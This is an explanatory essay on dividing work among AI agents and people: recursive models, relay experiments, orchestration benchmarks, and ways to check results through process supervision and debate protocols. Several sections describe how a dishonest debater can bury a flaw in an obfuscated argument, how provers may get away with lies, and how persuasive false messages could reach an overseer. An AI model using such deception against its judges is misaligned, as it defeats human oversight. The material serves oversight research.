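| Classify entries and combine the results (OOLONG) | GPT-5 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
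| | Qwen3-Coder | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| List all pairs of entries that fit a description (OOLONG-Pairs) | GPT-5 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

The document collections had 6 to 11 million tokens, too many for either model's context, hence the zeros. Code alone produced most of the gain there, because a program can search for names and dates. Recursion mattered more when the model had to judge the meaning of every entry. Qwen3-Coder could have each line classified properly when it could call other models, but without those calls it fell back on keyword searches. The pairs task had only 20 questions, so the exact gains are uncertain, but GPT-5's rise from 43.9 to 76.0 is large. Recursion also cost less on average, at 39 cents a question compared with 69 for code alone.

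More layers generally helped GPT-5 and often hurt Qwen3-Coder. Qwen3-Coder made many errors in its code, and each extra layer gave it more chances to make them. It also tended to call other models for everything, making thousands of calls on basic tasks until Zhang and colleagues added a warning to its instructions.

They also tried GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems whose parts depend on each other. Recursion raised its overall score from 38.7 to 50.6 per cent and its chess score from 36.6 to 93.0, but its score fell from 26.0 to 5.6 on mathematics and from 40.4 to 11.0 on computer science. When the researchers added hints on how to split the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0, the computer science score to 46.0 and the overall score to 65.6. The model and its tools were the same and could do the parts, which suggests that much of the difficulty had been in working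 out how to split the problems.

Yang, Srebro and Li prove that a tree with a fixed number of layers can do no more than one agent that repeatedly summarises its own context. A tree of unlimited depth can do far more, assuming that some problems solvable in exponential time can't be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. In practice, however, even a depth of 1 made a large difference on the pairs task, where GPT-5 scored 58.0 and an agent that summarised its context scored 0.1. The theorem is about the best possible summaries, and real ones lose details. It also assumes that every worker has room for the complete input, so it doesn't directly apply to texts that have to stay outside the context.

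Yang, Srebro and Li also trained models to use recursion. They taught a 3-billion-parameter model to decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, by trying a value for one variable and calling itself on the rest. It solved 98 per cent of easy problems and 64 per cent of hard ones, which were larger than any it had trained on. Qwen3-235B, which was only prompted and had no training in the method, scored 88.0 and 51.4 per cent. Guessing would give 50. A test on Go with a 4×4 board was fairer, because all the models were the same size and learned from the same solutions. On positions that needed a longer search than those in training, the recursive model reproduced the complete solution 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.0 per cent for a model that kept everything in one context and 5.6 per cent for one that erased finished work.

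### Why a worker may do better with less

Length alone may not explain such gaps. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on the same arithmetic expressions, such as doubling a number, squaring the result and adding 1, keeping only the last digit. At every step, one model received the full record of the calculation, while the other received only the part it was working on. The researchers then tested both models on expressions whose records were longer than any in training.

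| Length of the record, relative to the longest in training | Saw only the current part | Saw the full record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2–2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| more than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Beyond twice the training length, the model with the full record was about as accurate as guessing one of ten digits at random. Yang, Li and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. In the training examples, an earlier result that is still visible may happen to equal the final answer, and copying it is simpler than calculating. The isolated model can't see that result, so it has to learn the calculation. The researchers prove that if the isolated model gets a subproblem right in training, it will get it right inside any larger problem, but the proof doesn't cover subproblems the model has never seen. Isolation can greatly help a model that learns from examples,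 even though it wouldn't help an ideal reasoner, which would ignore the irrelevant text.

The guarantee requires that the right answer to a subproblem depend only on what the worker sees, not on the rest of the job. This condition also helps define what a subproblem is. Suppose a worker sees one payment and a complete list of bank lines. Asking which lines have the same amount as the payment meets the condition, but asking which line the payment belongs to may not, because another payment of the same amount could be a better match for that line.

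Rafael Harth, in a series of posts also called *Factored Cognition*, asks what makes something "a subproblem" rather than "a part of a large problem". *Task Decomposition*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, similarly notes that parts which help people understand and manage a task can't always be solved independently. Harth explores the question with a mathematical model, then asks whether the work of the person in the tree stays feasible as the problems get harder.

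That second question is needed because independence alone is too weak a test. The question about cell 7 after step 20 is independent once the worker has the program and the starting tape, since nothing else in the job can change the answer. For a subproblem to be useful, somebody must also be able to think of it and know how to use the answer.

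## Tasks for which nobody knows a split in advance

Anyone can divide a ledger by month, but a mathematical puzzle or a vague suspicion of fraud has no such obvious parts, so somebody has to find the subtasks while working on the problem. Under the factored cognition hypothesis, that person also has only a few minutes. In 2018, Ought tested how people cope with this.

### A relay of programmers

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran an experiment for Ought called Relay, in which players took turns working on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both a mathematical idea and a working program. An easy one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the puzzle, an online document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, that player had to stop, and the next continued from the notes and code.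 Players could see the whole puzzle, and nobody told them how to divide the work.

Ought reported that 98 people signed up and made 281 ten-minute attempts on 40 puzzles. They solved four puzzles in about 47 hours of total work. One player working alone would have needed roughly 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle, and the average puzzle got seven turns, or 70 minutes. On average, then, the relays had about as much time as a single person would have needed, but the time was spread unevenly. Fifteen puzzles had fewer than five attempts, while the longest relay had 41 players. That relay made a lot of progress but probably failed because of one wrong line of code, which nobody found in their ten minutes.

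In some relays, the notes grew to ten pages, and a player could spend the whole turn reading them. Players made the most progress when someone had left them a next step they could do without understanding everything else. For example, one puzzle needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without knowing what it is for.

A simple model shows how much the notes matter. Suppose the players have done *W* minutes of useful work so far, and a new player needs *W*/5 minutes to read about it. That player then adds 10 − *W*/5 minutes of useful work, so after *n* turns the total is

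*W* = 50 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

The total useful work is 34 minutes after five turns and 45 after ten. It never reaches 50, because at that point reading the notes would take the whole turn. A puzzle that needs an hour of useful work would stay unsolved however many people joined. If better notes cut the reading time to *W*/20, the limit would rise to 200 minutes. A self-contained next step avoids the limit, because the player who does it can skip the notes.

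Ought drew few conclusions from the experiment. Most players were new to it, and they usually needed several attempts to learn to help the next player instead of making as much progress as possible themselves. Some might not have solved the puzzles even with unlimited time, so a failed relay doesn't show that splitting was at fault. Players also couldn't trust code from strangers, who sometimes introduced bugs. Ought had no proper comparison with people working alone on the same puzzles. Relay was probably less efficient than working alone, but the experiment can't show by how much, or whether a practised team would have been as efficient.

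Players seemed to benefit from using part of a turn to tidy the notes for the next player, writing tests for finished subproblems, and keeping a task list that showed which tasks were ready to start. These habits would suit AI agents too, although Ought didn't think it had learned anything substantial about which strategies were best.

In the same period, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with software called Mosaic, which made people split questions into a tree of subquestions. The seven to ten participants in each session mostly worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and usually had 90 seconds for each subquestion. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few. Ought was confident that with more practice and more time they could learn to solve such questions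 reliably. But this practice would teach them to split one familiar kind of question, which is easier than finding a split for a new kind.

### What companies can and can't show

Some alignment researchers think these results were predictable, because companies routinely have the same trouble. Ten engineers can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but they spend much of their time explaining things to each other, until each understands a large part of the whole. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change the software, or to notice that customers never needed such a precise laser. An engineer who has only the laser's specification won't think of either solution. These critics think that replacing the ten engineers with a hundred people who each spend a tenth of the time would ruin the project.

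Another of their examples is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who also knew the law would usually write a better contract than the two could together. For centuries people have had good reasons to solve this problem, and they still have no general solution.

The critics accept that large companies achieve things individuals can't, and that assembly lines and competitive markets split work very well. But a hundred people also put in a hundred times as many hours, and the factored cognition hypothesis requires that they succeed without any of them doing a large or complicated part of the thinking. Companies also tend to hire more people when they have work that can be divided, so their success can't show that tasks split in general. Their failures show that people often split design work badly, though a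 better split may have existed.

The critics could be right even if most tasks can be split. Someone who uses small workers to solve a very large problem, such as how to make advanced AI safe, has to split it many times, and a single part that can't be split may block the whole plan. If one subproblem in a thousand can't be split and the plan needs a thousand of them, the chance that all of them can be split is only 37 per cent (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37).

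That calculation is somewhat too pessimistic. An unsplittable subproblem does no harm if it is small enough for one worker, and there may be a way around it. As AI agents become able to do longer tasks alone, fewer subproblems will be both unsplittable and too large. The argument is therefore much stronger against a tree of people with 15 minutes each than against a team of agents that can each do a week's work. It also applies mainly to plans that use only small workers, because a company can otherwise give a part that can't be split to its best agent.

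### Would copies of one person do better?

HCH differs from a company in two ways that might matter. Its workers are copies of the same person, so they share the same values, and their labour is free, at least in the thought experiment. Economists explain many of the inefficiencies of firms by the different interests of the people in them. An employee may exaggerate their contribution or hide a problem that would make their department look bad. If everyone wanted the same thing, most of the inefficiencies in economists' models would disappear.

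The critics reply that a shared goal doesn't give workers the information they need. Suppose a thousand copies of Hugh, the person in Christiano's thought experiment, investigate a company's accounts and reach a wrong conclusion. They all want to know which answer caused the mistake, but finding it may be as hard as answering the original question. They also need to know how valuable each piece of work is to the others. In a firm, prices and budgets provide some of this information, and they would be useful even if nobody were selfish. Even small start-ups where nearly everyone shares the same aim have serious coordination problems.

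This reply is weaker if labour is free, because 99 per cent of the tree's workers could then find out which answers are reliable and improve how the work is divided. But finding out which answers are reliable is itself a difficult task with no known split, so those workers would face the original problem again.

I find a different advantage of copies more convincing, because it applies to real AI agents.

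A company has to train every employee in its procedures, but a developer can work out a procedure once and give it to every copy of an AI model. The translation guide for Bun worked this way, while the players in Relay had no such shared procedure.

Defenders of HCH also argue that small trials can't test it. If every worker asks two others and the tree has 100 layers, it contains 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 workers, or about 1.3 million trillion trillion. A tree of that size needn't solve problems the way a person or a company does. It could try every split anyone can think of and keep whatever works. Ten rounds of splitting a problem in two lead to 1,024 workers in the bottom layer, but if each worker tries ten possible splits instead of one, that layer needs about 10 trillion (20¹⁰). No company could use that many workers, but the imagined tree easily could, provided that the workers can recognise a good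 result when they get one.

This is a fair reason not to treat 47 hours of puzzles as a refutation of HCH, but it also means that no feasible trial could support HCH at that scale. Critics point out that bureaucracies usually get worse as they grow. For anyone who plans to use a few dozen or a few thousand agents, trials of that size are the relevant evidence.

### Workers who leave too early

Another objection concerns what it means to understand something. A programmer may believe that Python code runs the same way on Windows and on a Mac. This isn't quite true, but it rarely causes trouble, because the programmer also knows many exceptions and recalls each one only when it applies, such as when the code contains a file path or draws a window on the screen. On this view, understanding consists largely of such pieces of knowledge, each of which stays in the background until something makes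 it relevant.

Someone who has said nothing for the first half hour of a meeting can still speak up when a colleague suggests an idea that they tried last week without success. A worker with a subtask is like someone who gives a report at the start of the meeting and leaves. The worker can't know which of the things it has noticed will matter later, and whoever continues the task doesn't know what to ask it.

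The company could keep all its agents available and show each of them every new finding. But with 1,000 agents, every context would fill up with other agents' reports, which brings back the long context the company wanted to avoid. Keeping the findings in shared records that agents can search takes up less context, but an agent has to know what to search for.

The objection is based on introspection, so it can't establish how much a split will lose. But it fits the hidden-profile experiments, in which groups of language models usually missed the right answer until every agent shared all its facts. It also suggests that a split will lose little when the task rarely brings unexpected exceptions to mind, as in adding up a column of figures, and more when the task does so constantly, as in designing a product or investigating a fraud.

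### A split may exist and still be hard to find

The critics' arguments combine two claims. One is that some tasks have no good split. The other is that a good split exists, but finding it takes as much insight as solving the task.

A well-known puzzle shows the difference. Take a chessboard and remove two diagonally opposite corners, which leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover the board if each covers two neighbouring squares? Three small questions settle the matter:

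- How many dark and how many light squares are left? (32 of one colour and 30 of the other, because opposite corners have the same colour.)
- How many squares of each colour does a domino cover? (One.)
- Can 31 dominoes therefore cover 32 squares of one colour? (No.)

A child could answer each of these questions without having seen the puzzle, but anyone who thinks to ask about the colours has almost solved it. Someone who doesn't could still split the task by trying every way to place the first domino, then the second, and so on. That split needs no insight, but it takes far more work and doesn't show why the dominoes don't fit.

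Once a mathematician has found a proof and written it down, different people can generally check different lines of it, and most of them needn't understand the whole. Splitting is therefore much more promising for checking an argument than for finding one.

People who solve a hard problem alone usually ask a question, learn something from the answer and ask a better question, rather than working through a list of subproblems written in advance. Suppose each answer increases understanding by a fixed percentage. A worker in the tree has time for 20 questions, and each answer adds 10 per cent because other workers have put a lot of effort into it. Its understanding grows by a factor of 6.7 (1.1²⁰). A person who thinks for years might ask 10,000 questions whose answers add only 0.1 per cent each, and their understanding would grow by a factor of about 22,000 (1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). These numbers are invented,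 and real progress is uneven and doesn't compound forever. But if better questions depend on earlier answers, a worker may be limited more by how many rounds of questions and answers it has time for than by how much help it gets.

The worker could ask a copy what to ask next, but to get a useful reply, it would have to pass on what it had learned so far, including half-formed ideas that are hard to put into words. A series of workers could also continue the questioning for years, as in Relay, if their notes preserved enough of what each had understood.

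The remedy depends on which claim is true of the task. If a task has no good split, one agent should do it. If a good split exists but is hard to find, it makes sense to put a lot of effort into finding it, perhaps by giving the strongest model a large context and plenty of time, and then hand the pieces to cheaper workers. The share-price task was clearly of the second kind, because the researchers' own split helped GPT-5 a great deal while the automatic frameworks gained little.

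### Can models find the split themselves?

Models divide a task well when its wording already shows the parts. *OrchestraBench* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 arithmetic problems of the form (*a* + *b*) × (*c* − *d*), with various operations. When the model had to plan first, it found the intended three steps every time. But the brackets already show these steps, and the model also got every answer right without splitting the problems.

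Models occasionally make mistakes even when the split is obvious. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) gave models lists of independent items and told them to hand each item to a separate worker. GPT-5 put several items into one request in 3.2 per cent of its calls when delegation was optional and 0.9 per cent when it was required. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 4.5 and 2.7 per cent. In one case, a worker had to find the release years of at least five books at once.

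*AOrchestra* (2026) provides better evidence of how much the splitter matters. In its system, a main agent divides the task, writes instructions for subagents and uses their results. The table shows what happened when the researchers changed the main agent but kept Gemini-3-Flash as the worker.

| Main agent | Correct | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (Gemini-3-Flash works alone) | 49.1% | $0.07 |
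| Qwen3-8B, a small model | 57.0% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B after training for the role | 68.5% | $0.68 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 80.0% | $0.79 |

With the same workers, a stronger main agent answered 23 percentage points more of the questions correctly, and training the weak one closed half of that gap. Splitting is therefore partly a skill that models can learn, though the main agent also combined the results, and some of the improvement may have come from combining them better. The single agent cost less than a tenth as much as the best system, so the two were not compared at equal cost.

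Combining results seems to be harder than splitting the task. *SwarmBench* (2026) had a language model rate how well ten models divided tasks, delegated them and put the results together. The models consistently scored lowest on combining, especially the weaker ones. But a judge that reads a plan can tell only whether the split looks sensible, and a bad split, such as dividing the chessboard into four quarters, might look sensible too.

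Developers have also begun to train models to decide how to split tasks. The model in *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) learns whether to split a task, how finely, and which model should do each piece, all under a cost limit. Learning these together makes sense because a piece that is too large for a cheap model may be the right size for a better one. However, none of these tests focuses on tasks that even experts don't know how to split well.

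### How AI solved open problems in mathematics

Nobody knows in advance how to split an open problem in mathematics. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for about 50 years. The conjecture states that every network of points and links has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice, unless the network contains a link whose removal would cut part of it off. On a cube, for example, the loops around the six faces together use every edge exactly twice.

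The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that 64 subagents worked in parallel for just under an hour. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says that this "ultra" mode uses subagents to speed up complex work, while a "max" setting gives the model the most time to reason. OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* defines the terms and asks the model to resolve the conjecture completely.

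This shows that a team of agents can solve a famous open problem, but we can't tell from the number of agents how much they gained from dividing the work. Suppose a single attempt at a proof has a 5 per cent chance of success. If 64 agents each attempt the whole proof independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96 per cent (1 − 0.95⁶⁴). They can do this without splitting the task, as long as there is a way to recognise a correct proof. Separating the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of making more attempts would take two other runs, one with a single agent given the same total computation and one with 64 agents that don't communicate.

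In October, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the papers fall into 372 groups of related results and that the model had received about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking computation. Splitting the whole collection was trivial because each problem could be attempted separately and a failure on one did not harm the others. But the computation figure does not show whether a proof came from one long run or from several agents, or whether those agents divided it into parts.

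An earlier release has similar gaps. In August, OpenAI published ten proofs by an internal version of Astra, on problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) notes that each proof cost less than 2,000 dollars at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, but that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. OpenAI released the model's reconstruction of how the proofs came together, but not the original reasoning. Such a reconstruction can make the work look neatly divided even if the model found the main idea first and the parts afterwards.

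If three hours of computation is typical, many open problems may be small enough for one strong agent to solve without splitting them. A company that suspects fraud can't copy the method so easily, because no program can confirm a theory about an employee as it can a formal proof. The company could instead have one agent read samples from the whole ledger and turn each suspicion into a narrow search, such as listing every supplier that shares an address with an employee. Small workers would run the searches on all 12,000 payments, and the same agent would read the results before deciding what to look for next.

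## Checking a result that no one has seen whole

However the company splits its fraud investigation, the final report is based on 12,000 payments, and no person or agent has read all the work behind it. Someone still has to decide whether to believe the report. Supporters of factored cognition expected splitting to make this easier, because a person can check a small step even when the whole result is too large to check.

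### Judging the steps or judging the result

Ought (2022) uses the example of an AI that advises a business to show the difference between supervising results and supervising steps. Under outcome supervision, the adviser trains on the company's returns and learns to recommend the hires and product launches that look good in hindsight. Under process supervision, it imitates decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining them thoroughly. The two can also be combined, with an opaque predictor choosing among options that look equally good to the supervisor.

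Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* gives two reasons to prefer supervising the steps. First, some tasks, such as long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research, have no outcomes to train on; nobody can wait 30 years to reward a forecast, for example. Second, a system that optimises a measure of success may learn to game it, as an adviser rewarded for this year's profit could by recommending cuts to maintenance.

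Some evidence suggests that supervising steps also improves results. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compared supervising steps with supervising outcomes on maths problems, and supervising steps did significantly better even when judged only by final answers. But a written solution to a maths problem consists of steps that a person can mark right or wrong, which is seldom true of a business decision. Sceptics add that a system with thousands of supervised parts can be as hard to predict as a program with thousands of lines. They also expect companies to come under pressure to tune the whole system for results.

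Approving every step is the same as approving the result only if every step is true and the steps together imply the conclusion. A checker usually knows only that each step looks right. The chance that all the steps are right depends on how the errors are distributed. Each of 100 steps may look 99 per cent likely to be right even though it is certain that one of them is wrong, and a checker who looks at them one at a time can't tell.

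### Judging one step of an argument about a film

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument when each sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, with subclaims, each supported by quotes. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes that undermined the argument.

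The judges did not see the review. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes. At least four people judged each step, and one weak step was enough to make the whole argument fail. For comparison, other judges saw the main claim alone, or with a few quotes and no subclaims.

| What the judges evaluated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
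|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| The claim with subclaims and quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

With subclaims and quotes, the method classified 34 of 49 claims correctly, while guessing would get about half right. It accepted only one false claim, the kind of error Ought most wanted to avoid, but it also rejected more than half of the true claims. The results don't show whether using subclaims with quotes worked better than using quotes alone.

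These figures are also inflated, because Ought chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the data. Under another reasonable cut-off, accuracy on the arguments with subclaims fell from 69 to 59 per cent. The choice mattered so much because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps, although no argument had more than about five steps. On average, they also tended to believe most steps, including steps in arguments for false claims. The best cut-off depended almost entirely on the most sceptical judge, and a step passed if that judge thought it at least 23 per cent likely to be true.

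Giving sceptics a veto wouldn't work for long arguments. If the judges wrongly reject one valid step in ten, a sound five-step argument passes 59 per cent of the time, and a sound 100-step one about once in 38,000 attempts.

Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under one cut-off. In eight of them, the judges had not noticed that important evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic view of history, not its politics. The second expert couldn't point out the gap, because the rules allowed only quotes, and no quote can show that something is absent.

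Other arguments misled the judges because the context was spread over the whole review. Two quotes called a group of activists "kids" and "brats", which made the activists sound like high-school students. Remarks elsewhere in the review showed that they were older, but the remarks didn't fit into the 200 characters that the second expert could quote. Ought suggested larger trees and rebuttals in the expert's own words as remedies, but did not test them in this experiment. Ought's staff had written the claims and arguments, so the findings may not apply to claims from other sources.

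### Following a single branch

Judging every step also becomes a lot of work as an argument grows. If every claim rests on three subclaims, the tenth layer of the tree has 59,049 of them. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, the judge can follow a single branch instead. One AI system defends an answer with a few subclaims, and its opponent picks the one it considers false. The first system defends that subclaim with smaller ones, and this continues until the dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle. In this tree, the opponent makes ten choices and the judge makes one judgment.

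*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The opponent objects that one function returns the wrong value. The defender traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes one step, a call to a software library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version. A judge can check which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the change.

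Debate can help a judge who is weaker than the debaters. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues to the judge unopposed. On code, logic and maths, debate did better as long as the judge was capable enough, for example when Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged.

But following one branch works only if the opponent can tell which subclaim is false. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) on debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find, even for someone who knew the conclusion was wrong. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

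Their simplest illustration uses the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that this number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into 100 ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. The smaller prime lies in one of the ranges, so exactly one of the 100 claims is false. If the prime is equally likely to be in any range, each claim looks 99 per cent likely to be true, even to the debater who made it.

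The opponent knows that one claim is false but can only pick a range at random. Assuming the judge can settle the dispute about a single range, the dishonest debater wins 99 debates out of 100. The two sides would need 69 debates for an even chance of finding the false claim, and 299 for a 95 per cent chance. Checking all 100 ranges would take less work.

Suppose an honest debater gives a correct argument of 100 steps, and a dishonest opponent insists that one step is wrong but cannot say which. The judge sees almost the same thing as before, because in either case the step the debate reaches will almost certainly be correct. Someone would have to check nearly all the steps to find out which debater is right.

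Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge might spot the trick with prime numbers, since it is an odd way to argue that a number is prime. In the physics problems they studied, however, they could always build a dishonest argument that resembled an honest one. In an example from logic, a debater defends a false claim F by picking a statement A that has a 50 per cent chance of being true, then arguing for both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Splitting each claim again in a similar way leaves one false claim among four, and after seven rounds there is one among 128.

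Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search of it would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument must therefore be short, or so robust that only many flaws together could overturn it. They expected the same limit to apply to iterated amplification. A tree of subquestions may include some that the model can't answer, and nobody can reliably tell whether the tree's result is right or wrong without working through the whole tree.

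### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with a form of debate between two AI systems, a prover and an estimator. The prover defends an answer. The estimator, its opponent, only gives probabilities and doesn't have to find the flaw.

1. The prover answers the question. The estimator gives a probability for each possible answer, and the more likely it considers the prover's answer, the larger the prover's expected starting reward.
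2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. If these probabilities imply that the estimator's previous one was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover gains. If it was wrong in the other direction, the prover loses.
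5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with higher stakes.
6. When the claim is simple enough, a human judge decides whether it is true. The prover gains or loses by the size of the estimator's error.

Suppose the prover claims that the product of two primes is prime. The estimator gives this a probability of zero, so the prover starts with nothing. When the prover lists its 100 ranges, the estimator answers that exactly one of the 100 claims is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This is consistent with its first estimate, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison. The prover then has to pick a range, and the estimator puts the probability that the claim about it is true at 99 per cent. If the prover says that this is too low, it has a 99 per cent chance of gaining 0.01 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 0.99, so its expected gain is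 zero and the estimator has defeated the argument without knowing where the flaw is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover in this game earns at least a certain average reward against any estimator, provided it can answer all its own subclaims and its argument is stable in a sense explained below. They also proved that for every prover, some estimator limits the prover's average reward to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The prover therefore does best by answering correctly.

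The second result has practical limits. It concerns averages over many questions, so the prover may get away with some individual lies. The estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover if each claim splits into a few subclaims, but the bound on that computation grows eightfold with each subclaim, so ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion. The split into 100 ranges would therefore have to be gradual, for example by halving over seven rounds. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find a good estimator in some other way.

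### Arguments that one mistake can overturn

The stability condition limits how much an argument may depend on any one subclaim. Suppose the answers to the subclaims change at random, each with probability at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε, whatever the pattern of changes.

If a conclusion depends on 100 steps all being right, changing one at random always overturns it, although each step has only a 1 per cent chance of being changed. So ρ is 100. Suppose instead that the conclusion is that most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn it. Changing 17 of them at random gives each a 17/66 chance of being changed, or about 26 per cent, so ρ is about 3.9.

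An unstable argument loses even if it is correct. The estimator could be wrong by only one percentage point about each step and still be completely wrong about the conclusion, and the prover couldn't win enough to make up for it. The protocol therefore rejects the honest 100-step argument along with the dishonest one.

Beth Barnes objected to this in the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). She admired the mathematics but didn't think the result should much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. The problem she and Christiano had posed was to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, and rejecting both doesn't solve it. The protocol excludes any argument in which every step has to be right, including an ordinary proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to a proof checker and using debate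 for conclusions with several independent lines of evidence. They have also corrected their main theorem, because an earlier version defined stability incorrectly.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) replaced the protocol with a simpler one for the same class of problems. The first debater splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second calculates ρ, and the first loses at once if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise the second debater picks a subclaim at random, favouring those the conclusion depends on most, and the debate continues there. If the first debater has lied about the studies, the second has at least a 26 per cent chance of picking a false claim, even without knowing which claims are false.

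Over *d* rounds, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. With three rounds and a ρ of 4, that is one in 64, so 191 debates are enough to catch a lie at least 95 per cent of the time. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking every claim at the bottom level would take 970,299 judgments. The guarantee also holds for each question, whereas the earlier one held only on average.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions. For the 100-step argument, a checker allowed to be wrong one time in ten needs at least 80 judgments. Better rules therefore can't make long, fragile arguments much easier to check, though the debaters might still find a less fragile argument for the same conclusion.

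A proof that honesty is the best strategy doesn't show that models will learn it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play prover and estimator on questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. Many subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives and the way models learn, but the models may have been too weak. They kept the trees shallow, did not test hidden flaws, and say that their results don't refute the method.

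### When persuasive messages rise to the top

Debate assumes that somebody may be lying, but critics of HCH argue that a very large tree could mislead the person at the top even if every worker means well. A worker deep in the tree might ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to hear a certain argument. The worker above might find the argument compelling and pass it on. How far such a message travels depends on how convincing it is, whether or not it is true. A worker who receives two such messages passes on the more convincing one. The message that reaches the top may therefore be the most persuasive of an enormous number.

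The larger the tree, the more likely it is to contain a worker that produces a false message nobody can resist. If one worker in 10,000 does so, a team of 100 has a 1 per cent chance of containing such a worker, while a tree with a million workers in its bottom layer will have about 100 of them.

One proposed remedy is to let workers test many of their subquestions by experiment, so that a false message has to pass tests as well as get past readers. If each of six layers catches half of the false messages that reach it, one or two of the 100 still reach the top. If each catches nine in ten, practically none do. The critics doubt that workers would test themselves so strictly, because people tend to avoid tests they expect to fail and to blame someone else's part when a prediction goes wrong. Having a different worker choose the tests would help. But long-range forecasts and policy decisions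 seldom allow a quick test, and these are among the tasks for which Ought recommended supervising steps.

### What a checker can do

A worker that sees only part of a task may be unable to judge the purpose of the whole, so the finished result still needs to be checked even if every worker approves.

If there is a test for the assembled result, it should be run first. Bun had its test suite, and the ledger can be checked against the bank's closing balance. For a fraud investigation, the company can create a test by planting known cases, such as ten invented invoices from a supplier that shares an employee's address. If the final report mentions only six, the agents are probably missing a good share of the real cases too.

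Random sampling can show how common errors are, but it will probably miss an error that occurs only once. Suppose a person checks 299 of the 12,000 matches and finds no mistakes. If 1 per cent of all matches were wrong, this would happen only about 5 per cent of the time, so there are probably fewer than 120 errors. But if only one match is wrong, the sample has a 2.5 per cent chance of including it. A clean sample of this size is therefore enough only for a conclusion that would still be right with about 120 errors, such as a rough estimate of the company's total spending. If a conclusion depends on one payment, the checker has to look at that payment. It makes sense to check the claims that matter most to the conclusion more often, as in Li and colleagues' protocol.

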